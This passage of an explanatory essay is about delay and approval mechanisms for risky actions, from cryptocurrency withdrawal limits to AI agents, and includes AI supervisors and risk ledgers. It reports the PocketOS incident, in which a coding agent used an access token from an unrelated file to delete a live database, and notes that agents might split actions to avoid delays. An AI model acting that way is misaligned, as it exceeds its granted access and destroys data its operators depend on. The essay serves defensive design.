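Because a thief could split withdrawals across many accounts, Parallel also added up each day's withdrawals from the whole pool. Once the day's total passed 1.875 million USDC, it delayed every withdrawal by an extra ten minutes. This limit does little to prevent splitting. A thief with 18 accounts could withdraw 104,000 USDC from each, or about 1.87 million in total, after one block, while a single withdrawal of that size would have taken at least six hours. Beyond the pool limit, the thief's small withdrawals would be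 delayed by only about ten minutes.

Ten minutes might be enough for an automatic monitor to freeze the pool, but it is hardly enough for people to investigate. The pool limit would have to trigger the full six-hour delay to meet the condition on slow movement, and that would delay every user on a busy day. Some limits were also low enough to cause trouble for ordinary users. The pool limit for DAI, another stablecoin, was 17,500, but individual withdrawals of up to 40,000 counted as small, so one small withdrawal could impose the extra ten minutes on everyone.

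### Many accounts, patience and false prices

A ledger for each user is weak wherever accounts are easy to create. If every account can move $10,000 a day without a wait, 100 accounts can move $1 million. It is safer to attach the ledger to whatever could suffer the loss. The treasury should add up everything that leaves its wallet, regardless of who receives it, and a bridge should add up everything that leaves a blockchain.

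An organisation with several wallets still needs to add up transactions across all of them. Ripple's wallet service can limit single transactions and totals over a rolling window, but customers have to set these limits separately for each wallet. A company with ten wallets, each limited to $10,000 a day, could lose $100,000 in a day without breaking any of its limits.

If a service can't verify who owns its accounts, it can look for signs that they belong together, such as a shared device or the same recipient. These signs can link unrelated people, since students in one house may share an internet connection, and they can miss a careful thief who uses a separate device for every account. A suspected link can justify holding a transfer for an hour while somebody checks, but it would be poor grounds for freezing the accounts.

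A rolling window does little against a patient thief. In the repaired treasury, somebody who takes just under 1 ETH a day will have almost 30 ETH, about $46,000, after a month. A second limit can cover the longer period, for example by imposing the one-day wait once undelayed payments reach 10 ETH in 30 days. The treasury's 40 trivial payments come to 8 ETH a month, so they would still go out immediately. That would leave the thief 2 ETH a month before further payments had to wait, which would give a canceller time to see them. Somebody also has to check the accounts each month, since a theft of 1 ETH a month could stay within both limits for years.

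A total in dollars is only as accurate as the prices used to calculate it. The Governor multiplies each token amount by the higher of two prices, a floor stored in the software and a live price that it collects every five to ten minutes. If the live price is wrongly low, the floor prevents a large transfer from being counted as a small one. This protection weakens as the floor goes out of date. If a token has risen from $1 to $10 since the last software update and the live price wrongly falls to zero, the Governor would count $1 million of the token as $100,000. If the token has instead dropped from $10 to $1, the Governor counts every transfer of it at ten times its real value, which uses up the daily limit ten times too fast.

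Trail of Bits' *Wormhole Governors and Watchers* (2023), a security review, noted that the Governor relied on a single outside source for live prices. Using the median of three independent prices would help, because one bad source couldn't move it far. The Governor also ignores tokens that are not on its list, partly because little-traded tokens have unreliable prices. This prevents a bogus price from using up everyone's allowance, but transfers of those tokens are never delayed.

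### When one user fills a shared limit

A shared limit is harder to evade by splitting transfers among many accounts, but it lets one person delay everyone else. The Governor's designers knowingly accepted this. According to tbjump, preventing a single bad actor from delaying most transfers was not a goal. Before Wormhole counted net flows, such an attack needed little money, since the attacker could send the same $90,000 in a loop and pay only the fees. It now takes more money, at least with the stablecoins that count in both directions, because the attacker has to leave the funds on the destination chain.

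A day's delay is reasonable if the alternative is losing everything in the bridge, but a thief could also flood the queue to hide a theft. If Guardians normally examine ten held transfers a day and suddenly have 1,717, they may take much longer to find the counterfeit one. Under the delay formula, the initial wait should be longer when detection is slower, but the Governor releases transfers after 24 hours unless a Guardian deletes them or restarts the clock. A sudden rise in the queue should therefore trigger a separate alarm, and Guardians should start with the largest groups of transfers that share a source or a recipient.

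Reserving part of the limit can protect regular users. Suppose a bridge with a $1 million daily limit reserves $400,000 for accounts that are more than 90 days old and lets each of them use at most $2,000 of it a day. Someone with only new accounts could exhaust only the other $600,000. Using up the reserved part would take 200 old accounts, which an attacker would have to prepare three months in advance. The total that can leave without a wait is still $1 million, so the reservation doesn't increase the amount a thief could take without one. The reservation would not have helped much during the Sei launch, though, because hardly anyone had an old account there.

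## Deciding when an AI agent's many steps are one action

Running totals work for money because two payments of $500 move as much as one of $1,000, but an AI agent's steps have no common unit. An agent might copy a file, change who can open a folder, delete a backup and send three emails, and the number of steps doesn't show how much damage they could do together. An agent can split an action into steps too small to trigger a delay without intending to avoid one, since most software tasks take many small tool calls. It might also split an action deliberately, so the system should not rely on the agent's own explanation of what its steps are for.

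Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a builder can divide a project into parts that each seem too small to need a study.

### Rules against dividing a project

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026), a road, railway or transit project can have a study of its own only if it meets three conditions:

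- It connects logical end points and is long enough for the study to consider environmental matters broadly.
- It has *independent utility*, so it would be usable and worth the money even if nobody built anything else in the area.
- It does not restrict the alternatives for other improvements that are reasonably foreseeable.

Suppose a state plans a 30-mile road and seeks approval for the first ten miles, which end in a field. Nobody would pay for that section alone, so it has no independent utility and the state has to assess it with the rest. A ten-mile bypass around a town would probably pass, but it would fail the condition on alternatives if the only way to extend it led through a marsh.

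The independent utility test survived the government's withdrawal of broader federal rules in April 2025. Those rules, from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had required every federal agency to consider closely connected projects together. For example, the D.C. Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, ruled against an energy regulator that had approved about 40 miles of gas pipeline without considering three linked projects by the same company. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revision of National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2025), an interim rule from July, kept the test for roads, railways and transit, as did the final rule of September 2026.

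In environmental review, U.S. agencies now have more freedom to study projects separately. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County* that an agency approving a project need not consider the effects of a separate project just because the first may lead to it. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner report in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* that federal appeals courts heard four claims of wrongly divided projects that year and rejected them all, three of them after *Seven County*. One claim concerned a pipeline and the power plant it would supply. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the regulator did not have to study the two together because it had no authority over the plant.

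European Union law puts more weight on combined effects. Ireland had set sizes below which certain projects needed no assessment. In case C-392/96, the European Court of Justice (1999) ruled against Ireland, partly because developers could stay below those sizes by splitting projects. Suppose peat diggers need an assessment only above 50 hectares. Five companies could each dig 40 hectares of the same bog, with no plan to evade the rule, and destroy 200 hectares without an assessment. The court objected to this kind of result too, because if a country ignores cumulative effects, every project of a certain type may escape assessment even when their combined effects are significant.

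### A sequence of four steps

An agent's steps can combine in the same way. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a cheaper storage service. Rebuilding the database from scratch would cost $1 million. The agent takes four steps:

1. It copies the data to the new service.
2. It gives its own account permission to delete backups on the old service.
3. It deletes the backup.
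4. It deletes the original.

Before the agent starts, each of the four steps looks cheap to reverse. The company could discard the copy, withdraw the permission, make another backup for $1,000, or restore a deleted original from the backup for $5,000, for a total of $6,000. But if the copying stopped halfway and nobody noticed, the four steps together lose the company $1 million.

The request to delete the original is the same in every row of the table below. The delays come from the delay formula, using the same costs as before.

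| What the company could still restore from | Loss if deleting the original is a mistake | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| A complete copy | $2,000 | None |
| The backup | $5,000 | None |
| Neither | $1 million | 26 hours |

If the agent deletes the original before the backup, deleting the backup becomes the step that costs the company $1 million. A rule that delays the deletion of databases but not of backups would therefore protect the company only if the agent deleted the backup first.

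A designer can use the independent utility test to group some of these steps. Permission to delete backups is useless unless somebody then deletes one, so it makes sense to assess the permission and the deletion together. But the test would treat the two deletions as separate, since each saves storage fees by itself. The condition on alternatives works better here. Deleting the backup may leave the company with no other way to recover the original, which is a reason to consider what might follow. The reasoning in the Irish case also covers this loss, because it depends on the steps' combined effect, whether or not they belong to one plan.

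Unlike a regulator, an agent's operator doesn't have to predict the earlier steps, because it has a record of them by the time the agent asks to delete the original. However, just as a regulator has limited authority, the old storage service has limited information. It receives the request to delete the original but has no record of the failed copy at the new service. The company that runs the agent therefore has to make the assessment, because it can see both.

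### Assessing the plan or the state of the system

One method is to assess the agent's plan before it starts. A reviewer who sees all four steps together can notice that the company will end up with a single unchecked copy, and one 26-hour delay can cover the whole plan. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system called CA2I that scores whole sequences of actions in advance. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, offers a manual version. It can collect changes to a project in a list, which the customer reviews before any of them take effect (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's blog).

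A plan is a poor guide once events depart from it. For example, a reviewer who approves a plan to copy a database and then delete the original assumes that the copying will work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, cite research in which individually safe tool calls caused harm because no step checked whether the previous one had succeeded. An agent may also add steps that nobody reviewed. Software can prevent this by running only the listed steps and restarting the delay whenever a step is added. This suits a database move, which engineers can describe in advance, but not fault-finding, where the agent has to see each result before it can choose the next step.

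Another method is for software to work out, before each step, what would exist afterwards and compare that with what existed when the task began. When the agent asks to delete the original database, the comparison shows that both the database and its backup would be gone, leaving one unchecked copy. The order and number of steps make no difference, so an agent that deletes 10,000 files one at a time gets the same assessment as one that deletes the whole folder.

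The result of a before-and-after comparison depends on its starting point. If a colleague deleted the backup on Monday and the agent begins work on Tuesday, a comparison with Tuesday morning shows only one deletion. If the operator starts a new task for every step, each comparison leaves out the earlier steps. Checking what would remain is safer than checking what has changed. If no tested copy would remain, the deletion should wait, regardless of who removed the other copies or when.

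The comparison also covers only the systems the software can inspect, so it misses an email that a customer has already read. If the agent makes a folder public for ten minutes and then private again, a comparison at the end of the task shows no change, even though a stranger may have downloaded the contents.

### Delaying only the commit point

An organisation can also let every step through except the *commit point*, the step after which nobody can undo the result. The agent then copies data and sets up the new service without interruption, and the organisation delays only the final erasure. Cordon, another system that Zhang and colleagues mention, similarly holds back the effects of several steps and treats them as one transaction.

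The commit point is a good place for a last check. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that paused an agent if required information was missing, if it couldn't confirm an earlier result, or if nobody had authorised a high-impact change. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios usable. A similar check could compare the record counts of the original database and its copy before the agent deletes the original. But roughly one hazardous action in ten still got through in the test, so a delay is needed even with a check.

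The main difficulty is that the commit point depends on the order of the steps. In the database example, it is whichever deletion removes the last usable copy, so a designer who chooses one deletion in advance will miss it when the steps come in another order. Some tasks also have many commit points. An agent that emails 500 customers can't take back any of the emails, and delaying only the last one protects only one customer. Holding the whole batch for ten minutes would protect all 500.

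### Keeping a ledger of risk

If an agent has to send its emails over several weeks, the system can't hold them all as one batch. A risk ledger is meant for cases like this, where many small risks add up. The system estimates the risk of each step, keeps a running total, and becomes more cautious once the total reaches a budget. Risk gives the steps a common unit that they otherwise lack, provided that the estimates are good.

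CASEL, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, includes an optional ledger. It is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. For each call, it estimates the probability of failure and rates the consequence of failure from 0 to 1, then multiplies the two to get the risk. The consequence starts from a fixed severity for each tool and rises with the scope of the request, such as the number of records it affects. CASEL also classes each call as read-only, reversible, compensable or irreversible. It then decides how to handle the call:

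1. If the request is too ambiguous, CASEL asks the user to clarify it.
2. If the agent's information is out of date, CASEL checks it again.
3. Otherwise, CASEL lists the responses that suit the reversibility class. It can try a reversible change in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system, and can ask a person to approve an irreversible one.
4. It removes direct execution from the list if the risk is above a set limit, then chooses the response with the lowest cost.
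5. If the ledger is switched on and running the call directly would take the total over budget, CASEL chooses a more cautious response.

The cost of a response is

cost = g·r + a·k + b·q

where r is the risk, g is the share of it that remains after the response, k is the computing the response needs, q is the burden on people, and a and b are weights.

Suppose three calls each have a 20% chance of failure and the weights are 0.02 and 0.015. CASEL directly runs a search with a consequence rating of 0.1, tries a reversible edit rated 0.5 in a sandbox, and asks a person to approve an irreversible transfer rated 0.9. For the transfer, the penalty is 0.18 for direct execution, about 0.10 for an automatic check and about 0.06 for human approval.

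A delay would fit the same formula. At the detection rate used earlier, a 26-hour wait leaves about 4% of the risk. Zhang and colleagues assume the same share remains after human approval.

They tested CASEL in a simulation, without real agents. They ran it 20 times, each time with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. Of these actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one serious failure, which they defined as a failed action with a consequence of 0.45 or more. Every method except the one with no checks used the same amount of computing.

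| Method | Tasks with a serious failure | Actions sent for human approval |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | None |
| Strongest checks on the actions most likely to fail | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Strongest checks on the actions with the highest risk | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL limited to automatic checks | 15.5% | None |
| CASEL with the ledger | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Most of CASEL's benefit came from matching the response to the action's reversibility. Without this matching, CASEL did slightly worse than checking the actions most likely to fail. Ranking actions by risk alone prevented a few more of the serious failures than CASEL, but it sent about 45% more actions to people for approval.

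The ledger raised the share of tasks with a serious failure from 7.0% to 11.8%. Once the total reached the budget, CASEL applied stronger checks to low-risk actions late in the task, which left less computing for riskier ones. The ledger also failed to keep harm within the budget. The budget limits average harm only if each risk estimate is at least as high as the true risk, and the estimates were too low for 54% of the actions that CASEL ran directly. With a budget of 0.04, the harm from those actions was 10% over the limit. The ledger also left out harm from actions that failed despite a check, which made up about half of all harm.

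This is fair evidence against allocating a fixed amount of computing according to a running total. A ledger that triggers delays could do better, because waiting uses hardly any computing, but it would still delay harmless steps late in a long task. The simulation also does not show how a ledger handles steps whose effects combine, because no action in it changed the consequences of a later one.

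A more basic reason to doubt that a ledger would help with the database move is that the software's rating of the deletion matters more than the total. If the software detects that no usable copy would remain, it will rate deleting the original as severe and hold it without any ledger. Otherwise, it will add the deletion to the ledger as a small risk. When Zhang and colleagues halved CASEL's estimates of consequence, the share of tasks with a serious failure rose to 18.8%. A ledger makes more sense for repeated risks of the same kind, such as hundreds of emails that each have a small chance of revealing something confidential.

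### Agents that share the work

A lead agent may hand parts of a task to *sub-agents*. Giving each sub-agent its own ledger has the same weakness as giving each wallet its own limit, so sub-agents, and any further sub-agents they start, should all draw on the lead agent's budget. Because they can work at the same time, the system has to check and update the shared total in a single step, as with payments from one wallet. One busy sub-agent could use up the whole budget, so the lead agent can reserve a part for each and take back any unused amount when that sub-agent finishes. Zhang and colleagues simulated tasks separately, so their results don't show how well a shared budget works.

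Even a shared budget would not prevent the worst mistake in the database example. Suppose one sub-agent confirms that the original exists and then deletes the backup, while another confirms that the backup exists and then deletes the original. If both check before either deletes, both checks succeed and the company loses both copies. Database engineers call this error *write skew*.

Two sub-agents can delete both copies of the same data if each relies on the copy that the other deletes. To prevent this, each sub-agent can reserve the copy it is relying on before it deletes the other one. If the first sub-agent has reserved the original, the software delays or refuses the second sub-agent's request to delete it. The storage system should keep these reservations, because a note in one agent's memory would not stop another agent or an employee from deleting the reserved copy.

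### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an account of the incident, about 30 hours later. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when it found that login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. To do so, it searched for an access token, a code that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

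Railway kept data for 48 hours after a customer deleted a volume on the dashboard, but it deleted volumes immediately when the instruction came through its API, the interface for software that the agent used. Abdelwahab confirms this difference. Another customer had lost data through the API 11 days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes, and a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

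Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay with a way to cancel would probably have saved the database. The delay needed to be in the part of the system that erases data, since every deletion request passes through it.

Enforcing a declared plan would also have blocked the deletion, because the plan for a routine test task would not have included it. A check on the system's state could have raised an alarm when the agent picked up a token with access to the entire account, and again when it asked to delete a volume the live service was using. A ledger would probably not have helped, because a single call did almost all of the damage.

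When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the mistake is plausible because the request identified the volume only by a code, with nothing to show that customers depended on it.

That one call also removed the backups from view, combining the last two steps of the database example. Crane wrote that the latest usable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and he says the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The loss was still serious because rental companies had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payments and emails.

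On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays deleting backups too. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This confirmation would protect customers even if nobody noticed the deletion within two days, but a person would have to confirm every routine deletion by a script. With Railway's delay, scripts can carry on immediately because only the erasure waits. The main drawback is two more days of storage, though the delay could also do harm if a customer urgently needs to erase leaked data.

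The new delay can be hard to see. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer describes trying to delete volumes that were not attached to any service. Railway reported success without mentioning the 48-hour delay. Because the volumes were still there afterwards, the customer assumed the command had failed, and worked out the reason only on the fifth attempt. The volumes did not appear on the dashboard, so an email was the only notice that the customer could still restore them. An agent that misread the response in the same way might look for a more forceful command. Railway could avoid this by stating in its response when the volumes will be erased and which command cancels the erasure.

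## Reviewing, exempting and changing the delays

The email a Railway customer gets about a waiting deletion is useful only if somebody reads it within 48 hours. That is easy with one deletion a month. But a company whose agents work all day can have dozens of actions waiting at once, and reviewers may not have time to review them all.

### Matching held actions to reviewers' time

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and the company delays every irreversible one. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, the rate Anthropic found, the company holds 80 a day. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes eight hours. A reviewer with only two hours can read 20, and the other 60 take effect unread.

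A longer delay doesn't get more actions reviewed. If actions wait two days instead of one, 80 still arrive every day and the reviewer still reads 20, so the other 60 go through unread a day later. The company has to hold fewer actions or increase its reviewing capacity.

It also needs some spare capacity, because requests arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average number of hours from request to decision is

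1/(m − a)

where m is the number of actions a reviewer can handle in an hour and a is the number that arrive. A reviewer who can handle ten an hour takes 30 minutes on average if eight arrive, an hour if nine do, and five hours at 9.8. A delay that suits a quiet month may therefore be too short in a busy one.

When reviewers can't read everything, they cover more of the expected loss by starting with the actions that carry the most. If 20 of the 80 actions carry 90% of the loss, a reviewer who reads those 20 covers 90% of it, while one who reads 20 at random covers about 25% on average. Reviewing a few random picks is still worthwhile, because otherwise a thief who makes a request look unimportant can be sure that nobody will read it.

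### An AI supervisor before each irreversible action

An AI model can make the first check. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a supervising model could rescue a failing agent by intervening once, just before an irreversible action. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, on tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. The supervisor saw the work so far and the proposed action before every refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment, and before the agent declared the task finished. It could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It wasn't told whether the agent would fail.

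The test used 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. To measure an intervention's effect, the researchers restored the simulated office to its state just before the intervention, carried out the supervisor's action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, then five more times with the agent's own action instead. The effect is the difference between the two success rates, so a supervisor gets no credit if the agent would have recovered anyway.

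| Supervisor | Rise in success rate on failing runs | Needless interventions, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 3 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so finding a fix was harder than raising an alarm. That is encouraging for a delay system, where the supervisor only has to hold the action until a person looks at it.

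The needless interventions did no measurable harm. They changed the average success rate on the good runs by at most 0.8 points, because the supervisor usually sent a refund or email in place of the agent's own and the agent still finished the task. Canale and Soulis also deducted five points for every intervention to represent the interruption. With that penalty, and assuming needless interventions did no other harm, Gemini 3.8 Flash would be worth using if more than about 1% of runs were heading for failure, and GPT-6 Luna if more than about 5% were. The penalty is arbitrary, though, and delaying an urgent refund by a day could do far more harm than five points represents.

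Most runs in the test were failing, whereas most runs in a working business presumably succeed. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs a day and 5% of them will fail without intervention. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates, the company would get about 48 justified alarms and 76 needless ones. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take just over 12 hours. Reviewing every irreversible step instead would take 1,700 hours, assuming six minutes per step and the test's average of 17 such steps per run. The number of needless alarms is very uncertain, because the test had only two in 25 successful runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%.

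A company should not choose a supervisor by how well it explains past failures. When GPT-6.1 Sol had the full record of a failed run, including the outcome, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did significantly better, so checking every irreversible action may not require an expensive model.

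The test covered only honest mistakes that small models made repeatedly, so it gives no evidence about an agent that hides what it is doing, or about planted instructions that mislead both the agent and the supervisor. Each action waited only for the supervisor's answer, not for a fixed delay. That suits an agent with many irreversible steps, because ten-minute delays on 17 successive steps would add almost three hours to the task.

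### Approvals in current guidance for agents

Current guidance for agents relies mainly on approval. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, divides an agent's actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The action goes ahead |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The action goes ahead and the operator hears about it |
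| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The action waits until a person approves it |

None of these tiers has a timed wait. An operator who gets a notification may learn of a mistake only after it has happened, and even a ten-minute delay would give them a chance to stop it.

For actions in the top tier, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. If reviewers receive 80 requests a day and have time to read 20, blocking by default stops the 60 actions that a delay would let through unread. The blocked work puts pressure on reviewers to approve requests without reading them, which AWS calls rubber-stamping.

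The two AWS documents differ on minor changes. The tiers above let an agent make low-risk, reversible changes by itself, but the second document requires a reviewer's approval even for low-risk ones. If 3,000 of the 10,000 daily calls change something and each approval takes a minute, reviewers would need 50 hours a day. That would encourage the rubber-stamping AWS warns about, so the tiers are more practical.

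AWS also recommends that automatic filters leave only the ambiguous cases for people to review, and that each request include a summary of the proposed action, the reason for it, and its possible consequences. If a good summary cuts a review from six minutes to three, a reviewer can check 40 actions instead of 20 in two hours, which adds as much capacity as a second reviewer.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which followed a May meeting of researchers, companies and governments, is less specific. It lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including human oversight and interruptibility (the ability to stop an agent while it is working), but not a timed wait. Yet both of these principles depend on having enough time, and nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Bengio and colleagues also point out that leading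 developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to check whether the oversight works.

Requiring approval is better if an action nobody has reviewed could ruin the organisation, and a delay is better if blocking a legitimate action would do more damage than letting it through unreviewed. A company could require approval to erase its only archive but let a $500 refund go out after an hour.

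### Working while an action waits

An agent can keep working while one of its actions is waiting. AWS describes a service that collects approvals in the background while the agent continues, so the user can come back later for the result.

Suppose an agent is closing a supplier's account, and the final payment of $1 million has to wait 26 hours. Nine hours of other work don't depend on the payment, and a last hour of work can start only after the money has gone. If the agent requests the payment first and does the nine hours of work during the wait, it finishes after 27 hours. If it does that work before requesting the payment, it finishes after 36.

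While an action is on hold, the software has to work out which other steps can go ahead. A step can go ahead if it doesn't need the held action's result and would still be right if somebody cancelled that action. If a payment to a supplier is on hold, for example, matching it to the bank statement has to wait because the payment hasn't been made yet. An email telling the supplier that the money is on its way could go out at once, but it would be wrong if somebody cancelled the payment, so it should wait too. Filing old contracts can go ahead because it makes sense whatever happens to the payment.

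The system should also clearly notify the agent that the payment is waiting and give a release time. Otherwise the agent may report the payment as complete, or request it again and pay the supplier twice. Since the agent keeps making changes during the wait, the system should repeat its checks just before it releases the payment.

### Pre-approved recipients

Exempting familiar recipients would remove many delays, because many delayed payments go to people the payer already knows. India's April proposal for a one-hour wait included such an exemption, even though the Reserve Bank of India warned that scammers might exploit it. Exempting a payee is riskier than exempting a single payment, because once a scammer has persuaded the victim to do it, every later payment goes through immediately. The proposal included no waiting period for adding a payee. The central bank has since dropped the compulsory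 wait, Deccan Chronicle reports, so the exemption no longer has a purpose.

Singapore's banks, which hold transfers that would empty an account too quickly, don't let customers avoid the hold by pre-authorising a transfer or a recipient. The Association of Banks in Singapore says this is for customers' own safety. The exemption for recognised billers is harder to abuse than a customer's own list would be, because a scammer would have to deceive the bank to become a recognised biller. Recurring payments are also exempt, but they are riskier because a scammer could ask the victim to set one up. The exemption should therefore apply to a new recurring payment only after a waiting period.

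Singapore's approach makes sense where the main danger is a deceived customer. Pre-approval works better against a thief who has broken into an account, as long as the approval doesn't take effect immediately. *Withdrawal Delay*, an undated technical guide to the cryptocurrency exchange Backpack, describes a delay that customers can set on their own withdrawals. A saved address skips the delay only after it has been in the customer's address book for longer than the delay. With a 24-hour delay, a thief who adds an address at noon on Monday can't use the exemption until after noon on Tuesday, by which time a delayed withdrawal requested on Monday at noon would also have gone through.

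The owner may get less warning, though. The guide lists emails about a new delay and a scheduled withdrawal, but none about a new address. A thief could add an address, wait a day and withdraw everything before the owner hears anything. The exchange should therefore alert the owner to new addresses as prominently as to withdrawals.

A limit on the amount would also help. If a treasury has paid a supplier $20,000 after the full delay, it could let later payments of up to $20,000 skip the delay but still count them in its running totals. Someone who took over the supplier's account could then steal some money without waiting, but not $1 million.

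Under similar AWS guidance for agents, a reviewer can approve a routine operation once for all future uses, but the approval should be revocable and cover only a specific command, form of request or resource. For example, it might let an agent delete files from one temporary folder but nowhere else. For high-risk operations, AWS recommends either not allowing such approvals or having a reviewer renew them regularly.

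### Fast lanes and claims of urgency

Actions that only reduce risk, such as cancelling a payment or freezing an account, should usually take effect at once. The stop switch in India's November draft works this way. MK reports that a single tap would block the customer's own payments, new recurring payments and registration of the account on new payment apps. The account could still receive money, and Business Standard notes that loan instalments would continue, so a customer who uses the switch wouldn't fall behind on a loan. Turning the switch off would require identity checks at least as strong as those for turning it on, and banks could add a waiting period.

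A pause can also help an attacker. Suppose a vault delays rule changes by seven days so that depositors can leave if they object. A thief who can pause the vault could propose a harmful change and then stop all withdrawals. After seven days the change would take effect while depositors were still unable to withdraw. To prevent this, a pause on withdrawals should also pause the countdown for pending changes, except for repairs that independent reviewers have approved. The pause should also end after a few days unless more people agree to extend it, so that no one person can keep the vault closed indefinitely.

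An unverified claim that a potentially harmful action is urgent is a reason to wait longer, because scammers routinely claim to be in a hurry. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the requester claims urgency for 80% of fraudulent payments but only 2% of honest ones. Then almost 4% of the "urgent" payments are fraudulent, about 38 times the usual rate. With the costs used earlier, the best delay for a $1 million payment rises from 26 hours to 55. A real emergency also makes waiting more expensive, but waiting would have to cost about $190 an hour instead of $5 to bring the best delay back to 26 hours.

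It is better to check whether an emergency is real than to judge how convincing the request sounds. If an agent says a website's security certificate expires tonight, software can read the date on the certificate. If a supplier demands payment within the hour, an employee can phone a number already on file. AWS advises against letting an AI model set an action's risk level if the model has read the untrusted text behind the request, because that text could influence its judgment. It recommends deciding by fixed rules, with the model's opinion as an extra input. The same reasoning applies to urgency, since an attacker can write "emergency" in an email as easily as "low risk".

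A pause can sometimes remove the urgency. In the earlier example of a flaw in a $10 million vault, if someone can pause the vault immediately, thieves can't use the flaw while programmers check the repair. The remaining cost of waiting is the inconvenience of a closed vault, and if that is $100 an hour, the best delay is again about 20 hours.

### Changing the rules

If a thief can shorten a delay immediately, the delay gives no protection. The theft from Term Finance began with an instruction that set a seven-day timelock to zero. Backpack's setting prevents this by making every change wait until the old delay has passed. If a thief with a customer's password and two-factor device changes a 24-hour delay to zero, the customer still has 24 hours to notice the email and lock the account before the change takes effect.

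The necessary wait follows from comparing the thief's two routes. Without changing anything, the thief has to wait for the old delay. By shortening it first, the thief has to wait for the change and then for the new delay. The second route is no faster if

wait for the change + new delay ≥ old delay

Cutting a delay from 24 hours to 18 requires a wait of at least six hours, and cutting it to zero requires the full 24. Waiting out the old delay before every cut is simpler and gives the owner the full period to notice the change.

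Backpack's guide describes storing only the newest setting and the one before it, so a tester should try requesting a delay of zero twice in a row. If the software treated the first zero as the old delay, the second request would remove the protection immediately.

Under Backpack's rules, even an increase in a delay takes effect only after the current delay has passed, so a customer who goes from 24 hours to 72 gets the extra protection a day later. Lengthening a delay normally reduces risk, so it could take effect immediately. A customer's first delay does start immediately, and it can last up to 60 days. Somebody who chose 60 days by mistake would have to wait 60 days to shorten it. A second confirmation for very long delays would make this less likely.

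Other changes can shorten a wait without touching the delay itself. Each should wait as long as the longest delay that it would shorten or weaken. In a treasury whose longest delay is seven days, that means seven days for each of these changes:

| Change | How a thief could use it |
|---|---|
| Raising the seven-day threshold from 100 ETH to 1,000 ETH | A payment of 500 ETH would wait two days instead of seven |
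| Replacing the source of ether prices, if the thresholds are in dollars | A false price could move a large payment into the lowest tier |
| Removing a canceller or limiting what they can cancel | Nobody could stop a theft while it waited |
| Adding an exemption, or shortening the window for a running total | A large payment could avoid the seven-day tier |

A price source can fail without warning, and the treasury can't go seven days without prices. The treasury can choose a backup in advance, after the normal wait, and let the software switch to it automatically. After the switch, the software can use the backup's price or the last reliable one, whichever is higher, until somebody has checked the backup. Wormhole's Governor also uses the higher of two prices.

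If cancellers can cancel their own removal, the organisation can never get rid of a bad one. If they can't, a thief could remove the canceller, wait seven days and then attempt the theft. The organisation can avoid both problems by letting cancellers stop everything except their own replacement, and by requiring a successor whom the proposer doesn't control to take over at the same moment. Depositors or other signers still have seven days to object to the successor.

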